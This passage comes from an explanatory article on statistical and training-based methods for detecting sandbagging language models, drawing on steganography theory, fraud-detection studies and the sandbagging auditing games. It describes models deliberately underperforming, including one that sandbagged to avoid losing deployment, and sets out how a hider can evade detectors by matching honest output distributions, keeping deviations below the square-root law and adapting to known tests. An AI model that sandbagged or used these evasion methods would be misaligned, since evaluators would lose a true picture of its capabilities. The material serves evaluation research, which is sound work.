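The evaluator should also check that the settings took effect, because 47 of the 105 models in Parikh's study varied as much as before when the requested temperature was 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors could significantly change a model's responses, even under greedy decoding.

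This method is circular if the model also hides something in the harmless runs. A model that deliberately fails every biology test will look the same on both sets of questions, because the comparison can detect only a difference between them. A related model used as the reference may share the behaviour, and an earlier version may differ for innocent reasons, as in the search for hidden messages. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers belonged to the same family, compared with the 43 that Parikh's calculation predicted. An evaluator without a trustworthy reference can compare the suspect with several imperfect ones. The evaluator can also add prompts without a real question, as Cacioli did, to reveal any letter the model picks by default.

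### How many flags are correct

Even with a good reference, most flags will be wrong if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1 run in 100 is sandbagged, and a test flags 90% of sandbagged runs and 10% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 sandbagged runs and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or about 8%, are correct. In general,

share of correct flags = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

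where b is the share of runs that are sandbagged, s is the share of those that the test flags, and f is the false-positive rate. If one run in five were sandbagged, 69% of flags would be correct. The same test is therefore much more informative about a model that evaluators already have reason to suspect.

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning a false alarm on the first does not make a false alarm on the second more likely. It helps much less if the same honest cause triggers both. In the last row of this table, half of the honest runs that fail the first test also fail the second.

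| Runs flagged by | Sandbagged | Honest | Share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Two correlated tests | 81 | 495 | 14% |

Answer-letter entropy and the share of the most common letter are strongly correlated, because an honest model that picks one letter too often can fail both tests. A test of open-ended answers would add more information than a second test of answer letters. Requiring two flags raises the number of sandbagged runs the evaluator misses from 10 to 19.

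Correlation between measurements can change how many clinical trials look suspicious. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) flagged 7.9% of trials as having groups that were too alike, assuming that the measurements within each trial were unrelated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4, the share would fall to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. The true correlations are unknown, so the survey does not establish that too many trials had overly similar groups.

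### Many tests, and tests chosen afterwards

An investigator who runs 20 independent tests on honest data, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a result counts as suspicious only if its p-value is below 0.0025.

Such corrections do not help if the reference distribution is wrong. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared unusual answers, using a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged pairs. The first version flagged 259 pairs. Some models avoid common answers in general, so two such models will share unusual ones without any special connection. A version that allowed for this flagged 515 pairs. When Parikh also allowed for how unusual each model's answers tend to be, the test flagged none. With only 96 categories, this last version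 could easily have missed a real connection.

Choosing a test after seeing the data has a similar effect to running many tests, but the number of alternatives is harder to count. In Parikh's study, newer models from six developers gave somewhat more conventional answers than older ones (p = 0.042). Excluding the Claude models from Fable 5 onwards, which had partly reversed the trend, lowered the p-value to 0.001. Parikh treats the second result as exploratory because the decision to exclude those models came after their scores were known. An evaluator who notices an odd pattern in a model's answers can write down a test and a threshold, then apply them to new runs.

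### Accuracy on known real and fabricated data

*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared real results from two well-known psychology experiments with results that researchers had invented for the same experiments. The first experiment had 39 invented and 36 real datasets, and the second had 28 invented and 21 real. Looking for groups with overly similar variances worked fairly well, provided the test allowed for real differences in variance. So did looking for unusually large effects. The reversed Fisher method performed poorly, and digit tests did no better than chance.

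*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025), a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, compared 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers, mostly from the same journals and years. Not every paper reported enough information for every test.

| Test | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
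| Reversed Fisher method | 0% flagged | 3.1% flagged |
| Averages impossible for the sample size (GRIM) | 2.0% of averages | 1.5% of averages |
| Standard deviations impossible for the sample size (GRIMMER) | 2.4% of those tested | 1.5% of those tested |
| Unusually large effects | 19 of 36 flagged | not tested |

GRIM uses the fact that 20 whole-number answers can average 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.48. Crone often had to estimate group sizes, which may have hidden some impossible values. The reversed Fisher result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Software extracted p-values of every kind, but the method is meant for comparisons between groups that should not differ. Only about half of the retracted papers could be analysed, and zero flags among 34 papers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 8%. The result is stronger evidence against automatic screening than against careful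 use of the method.

The most successful test in the thesis looked for ordinary outliers. The typical difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. Crone did not apply this test to the comparison papers one by one, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

Retracted papers also contained fewer reporting errors. In 0.9% of their results, the p-value was inconsistent with the other reported figures in a way that changed the conclusion, compared with 1.8% in the comparison papers. Crone suggests that fabricators may take extra care to avoid suspicion, which would be a form of over-regularity. But 6 of 34 retracted papers and 49 of 195 comparison papers contained such an error, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

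*Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* used simulated trials to compare a new statistical model with an older test that checks whether p-values are evenly spread.

| Simulated trials | Flagged by the older test | Flagged by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Half of one group's figures copied to the other | 95% | 16% |
| Honest, heavily rounded | 21% | 3% |
| Honest, small groups, yes-or-no characteristics | 32% | 2% |
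| Honest, lopsided measurements | 44% | 1% |
| Honest, strongly correlated measurements | 6% | 11% |

The new model raised far fewer false alarms in most cases but missed 84% of the copied tables. It detected 84% of tables in which the groups were too different. Over-regularity is harder to detect because a difference between groups can be arbitrarily large but not smaller than zero. One huge difference can be enough to flag a table, whereas small differences become suspicious only when there are many.

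### What a flag justifies

With these error rates, a flag justifies further inquiry but not a finding of concealment. Researchers who develop the tests mostly agree. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, showed that proving a table inconsistent with chance is extremely hard without knowing how its measurements are correlated, and they offer their own test only as a reason to investigate. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* advises against applying such tests widely or automatically and recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

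When testing a language model, an evaluator could first check the settings and the reference used for comparison, then repeat the test on new questions. If the regularity persists, the evaluator needs another kind of evidence, such as reasoning in which the model mentions failing on purpose, or a large rise in the score after a little extra training.

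## Hiders that copy the honest pattern

If a hider's output has exactly the same distribution as honest output, the tests described so far cannot detect the hiding. Few hiders can match the distribution exactly, and a mismatch too small to notice in ten answers may be obvious in a thousand. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) shows how the size of the mismatch limits how reliably any test can tell the two apart.

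### How much a mismatch reveals

Cachin treated detection as a choice between two explanations for the same output, an honest source and a hider. He measured the hider's security by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the honest distribution and the altered one:

D = Σ P(honest) · log₂[P(honest) / P(altered)]

Suppose an honest model chooses A and B equally often, while a hider chooses A 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4), or 0.029 bits per answer.

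This figure limits how rarely a test can be wrong. If f is the false-positive rate and m is the share of hiders that the test misses, then

f · log₂[f / (1 − m)] + (1 − f) · log₂[(1 − f) / m] ≤ D

With one answer and a false-positive rate of 5%, no test can catch more than 11% of such hiders, and the best test actually catches 6%. If the investigator must never accuse an honest source, the false-positive rate f is 0 and the miss rate m is at least 2^(−D), where D is the divergence in bits. At a divergence of 1 bit, at least half of the hiders therefore go undetected.

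The divergences of independent answers add up, and the share of missed hiders eventually falls exponentially. For the hider who chooses A 60% of the time:

| Answers | Total divergence | Hiders caught by the best test, at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 bits | 6% |
| 10 | 0.3 bits | 15% |
| 100 | 2.9 bits | 64% |
| 1,000 | 29 bits | over 99.99% |

A divergence of zero means that the hider produces every possible output with the same probability as an honest source. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, and a test that flags 5% of honest outputs will flag 5% of the hider's. No calculation on the output can increase the divergence, so this limit applies to every test of the output, including chi-square, entropy, person-fit and any method developed later.

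Cachin warned that the result depends on how accurately honest behaviour is described. A well-encrypted message looks like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden if the honest messages are also random bits, but no prison warden would let inmates exchange those.

### What a perfect copy requires

The hider first has to know the reference distribution. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) questions whether anyone could know it exactly for real material, or could confirm that a practical hiding scheme was perfect. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) considers it unlikely that anyone will build a perfect scheme for complex material such as digital media. Text written by a language model adds a further difficulty. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the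 gap between human writing and the model's normal output from the gap between that output and text carrying a message. A sender who poses as a human writer has to close both gaps, but one who openly uses a chatbot only has to close the second.

The hider also needs precise control over its output. GPT-4o lacked this control when it was asked to choose A 70% of the time and chose A every time.

Finally, the copy has to match the honest pattern on every statistic an investigator might examine, including how the output relates to its circumstances. Cachin's definition allows for outside information, such as the news or the weather, that affects what an honest person would write. Similarly, a sandbagging model has to account for the difficulty of each question, which affects how an honest model would answer.

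On reasoning questions, the weakened Qwen model built by Gan and colleagues made a mix of errors indistinguishable from that of a genuinely weaker model. Two people had sorted the errors in 740 transcripts into categories such as wrong calculation, wrong method and misunderstanding. The same categories did expose a deliberately sabotaged model. But at about the same accuracy, the weakened model gave its most common answer letter 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the weaker model.

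Gan and colleagues also considered a hider who knew about the letter test. In one setting, this hider could reduce the share of the favourite letter from 70% to 13%, though another letter then reached 35%. The correction also restored about half of the lost accuracy, so the hider looked more natural but underperformed much less than intended.

### The square-root law

An imperfect hider can stay undetected by deviating less as the amount of data grows. Ker states that in steganography, the amount of information someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available.

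The deviation a message causes grows in proportion to its length, while chance variation grows with the square root of the amount of data. Suppose each bit in an image has a 50% chance of being 1, and each bit used for a message has a 75% chance. In 10,000 bits, the number of 1s has a standard deviation of 50. Using 200 bits for a message adds 50 extra 1s on average, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In an image of a million bits, the standard deviation is 500. Using the same share of the image, 20,000 bits, would add 5,000 extra 1s on average, or ten standard deviations. To remain as safe as before, the sender can use only 2,000 bits, which is ten times as many in an image 100 times as large.

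Ker's simplest proof assumes independent bits, and Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended it to images in which neighbouring pixels are related. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested the law on three real hiding methods and found that the performance of then-current detectors followed it. In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) calls it a robust rule of thumb. The law does not apply to perfect schemes, whose capacity grows in proportion to the space.

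The same arithmetic applies to a model that favours an answer letter. A hider that chooses A 60% of the time has a 64% chance of being caught in 100 answers. To be no easier to catch in 10,000 answers, it can choose A at most about 51% of the time.

This assumes that the evaluator knows the honest rate exactly. If honest models choose A anywhere from 48% to 52% of the time, the evaluator can't distinguish a hider that chooses A 51% of the time from an honest model by its rate, however many answers the evaluator collects. For language models, collecting more answers from the suspect is usually easier than narrowing that range.

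### The auditing games

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI, with a collaborator at Anthropic, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which tested whether evaluators could catch models that imitate weaker ones. A red team prepared five language models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two models did badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm the concealed ability. The other three were honest, but the red team had given them misleading features to provoke false alarms.

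The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. For comparison, the blue team had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. The team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models before it was allowed to train them, then up to 80 more afterwards.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging | After training was allowed |
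|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks by imitating Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules required high confidence to win, so the percentages probably overstate how sure the team was.

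Black-box tests, which use only a model's output, did worst. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team suspected Yew because it had expected a model of that apparent size to do better. But Yew's padding did nothing, so Yew's answers had the same distribution as the trusted model's.

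An AI tool that read the transcripts flagged Baobab, which was honest, partly because it had answered 49.9% of the science questions correctly, "almost exactly 50%". One score near a round number is very weak evidence of concealment, unlike ten such scores in a row on fresh questions.

Trying different prompts to raise the models' scores was also misleading, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts. It did help with Oak, whose score on the hacking exercises rose by 8 percentage points.

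The sandbaggers did not incriminate themselves more often than the honest models. *Did you lie?* (2026) later asked a wider range of models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The unmodified Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and Llama-3.1-8B on six, while three other honest models never did.

Probes, which examine a model's activations, were arguably the best method in the first phase. Probes trained to recognise deception gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on sandbagging, which did about as well. They also tried sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into more interpretable features. These found some suspicious features in the sandbaggers, but also a feature associated with refusal in the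 original, honest Llama-3.3-70B.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with probes. A probe trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from its base model did so perfectly, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from models that had received harmless extra training. It was therefore detecting the extra training rather than the sandbagging. When the team instead trained probes to distinguish sandbagging models from these harmless ones, the probes met the team's standard on only one of five new training runs.

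The auditing games show that a model can imitate a weaker one well enough to escape detection by a determined team, but two sandbaggers and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The result also depended on the quality of the imitation. In an earlier practice game with cruder sandbaggers, the blue team caught one of the two by reading transcripts and accused none of the honest models.

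Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform directly, so they did not need to reason about it. Models that decide to sandbag because of something in the prompt may be easier to catch. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 sandbagged answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. In every answer, the sandbagging took place at least partly in the written reasoning. The analysis covered only answers already known to be sandbagged, so it does not show how often the same check would flag honest reasoning.

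### Adding noise to a model

Cachin's limit applies to the output an investigator observes. An evaluator who alters the model gets new output, and two models that gave identical answers before may answer differently after the same change.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to models' weights. This usually makes a model worse. In a sandbagging model, however, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, and the score then rises. The team tried many noise levels and calculated

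improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

On questions about hazardous knowledge, the ratio for Mistral-7B was 1.05 when the model answered normally and 2.48 when it was instructed to sandbag. The difference was smallest for a Llama model on the same questions, where the ratios were 1.07 and 1.18. A classifier that used only this ratio was 96% accurate on models left out of its training data. The method also worked on Mistral Large, which had no instructions to fail but underperformed after it was told that a high score would prevent its deployment.

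These comparisons favour the method, because the honest scores started higher and had less room to rise. A model that already scores 80% cannot have a ratio above 1.25. A harder test would compare a sandbagger with a genuinely weak model, whose ratio can be high by luck. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions gets 25 right on average, but its best of 100 attempts will typically be about 36, a ratio of 1.4.

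Later results were weaker. When the auditing-game researchers tested noise after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify individual cases of sandbagging. Gan and colleagues confirmed that noise rarely helps an honest model. Noise changed their original Qwen model's accuracy by less than a percentage point until accuracy suddenly collapsed.

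### Training on a correct answer

The most effective method in the auditing games was to train the suspect model on a single correct solution to a problem from the task. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The blue team used it to identify Cedar, but ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

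Such a rise does not prove sandbagging, because training can also improve honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning or drawing moves it had seen. The size of the rise also doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training may have been new learning.

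An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do does not need to determine whether its underperformance is deliberate. Training removes both kinds, and the higher score after training is the one that matters for safety. Detection is still useful because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out.

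The training has to match the task and the conditions in which the model underperforms. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its scores on others, but training Oak on reasoning puzzles did not improve its hacking score. Teaching the models not to refuse requests did not raise either sandbagger's performance. Soopal and colleagues studied small models that failed maths problems only when the prompt mentioned an audit. They trained one on 50 correct solutions to prompts that didn't mention an audit, and its accuracy on prompts that did fell from 4% to 1%.

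The method may also work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because it could cooperate during training and keep underperforming elsewhere. For open-ended research tasks, there may be no one who can write a correct solution to train on. Outside evaluators often lack permission to train the model.

### Secret, random and combined tests

Keeping a test secret forces a hider to guess which statistics it measures. In the experiments by Soopal and colleagues, a test of writing style initially distinguished answers given under audit from other answers with an AUC of 0.978. After the attackers learned what the test measured and adapted their model twice, the AUC fell to 0.560, barely better than guessing. Secrecy would have delayed this, but a hider who sees which models get flagged can learn something about the test from each result. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders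 to check that the evaluator did not choose the test after seeing the answers. The evaluator could solve this by depositing a sealed description of the test with a third party beforehand.

Choosing tests at random helps when a hider can prepare for some tests but not all. Suppose a hider can pass six of ten tests and always fails the other four. It has a 60% chance of passing one test chosen at random, but only a 1 in 6 chance of passing three. Running all ten would catch it every time but raise more false alarms. Ker describes a similar contest in steganography, where a sender divides a message among many files and an investigator combines the evidence from all of them. That contest has no "pure" solution, meaning that neither side has one fixed strategy that is always best.

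Combining statistics can expose a hider whose deviation on each one is too small to notice. If ten independent statistics are each one standard deviation from their honest average, in a direction the evaluator expects, testing one of them catches the hider 26% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. Testing their sum at the same rate catches it 94% of the time. But if every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the sum catches it only 38% of the time. The best combinations therefore use statistics that measure different things, as when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues paired person-fit with a check for changes in overall ability.

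None of these strategies works against a hider whose output matches the honest distribution perfectly. But a sandbagging model cannot benefit from imitating a weaker model everywhere, because it would then never use the ability it was hiding. The models built by Soopal and colleagues passed the style test, but one of them answered only 2.5% of the maths problems correctly when the prompt mentioned an audit, compared with 42.5% when it did not. An evaluator who compared scores under both conditions would have noticed the difference, but would first have had to discover that mentioning an audit triggered the drop.
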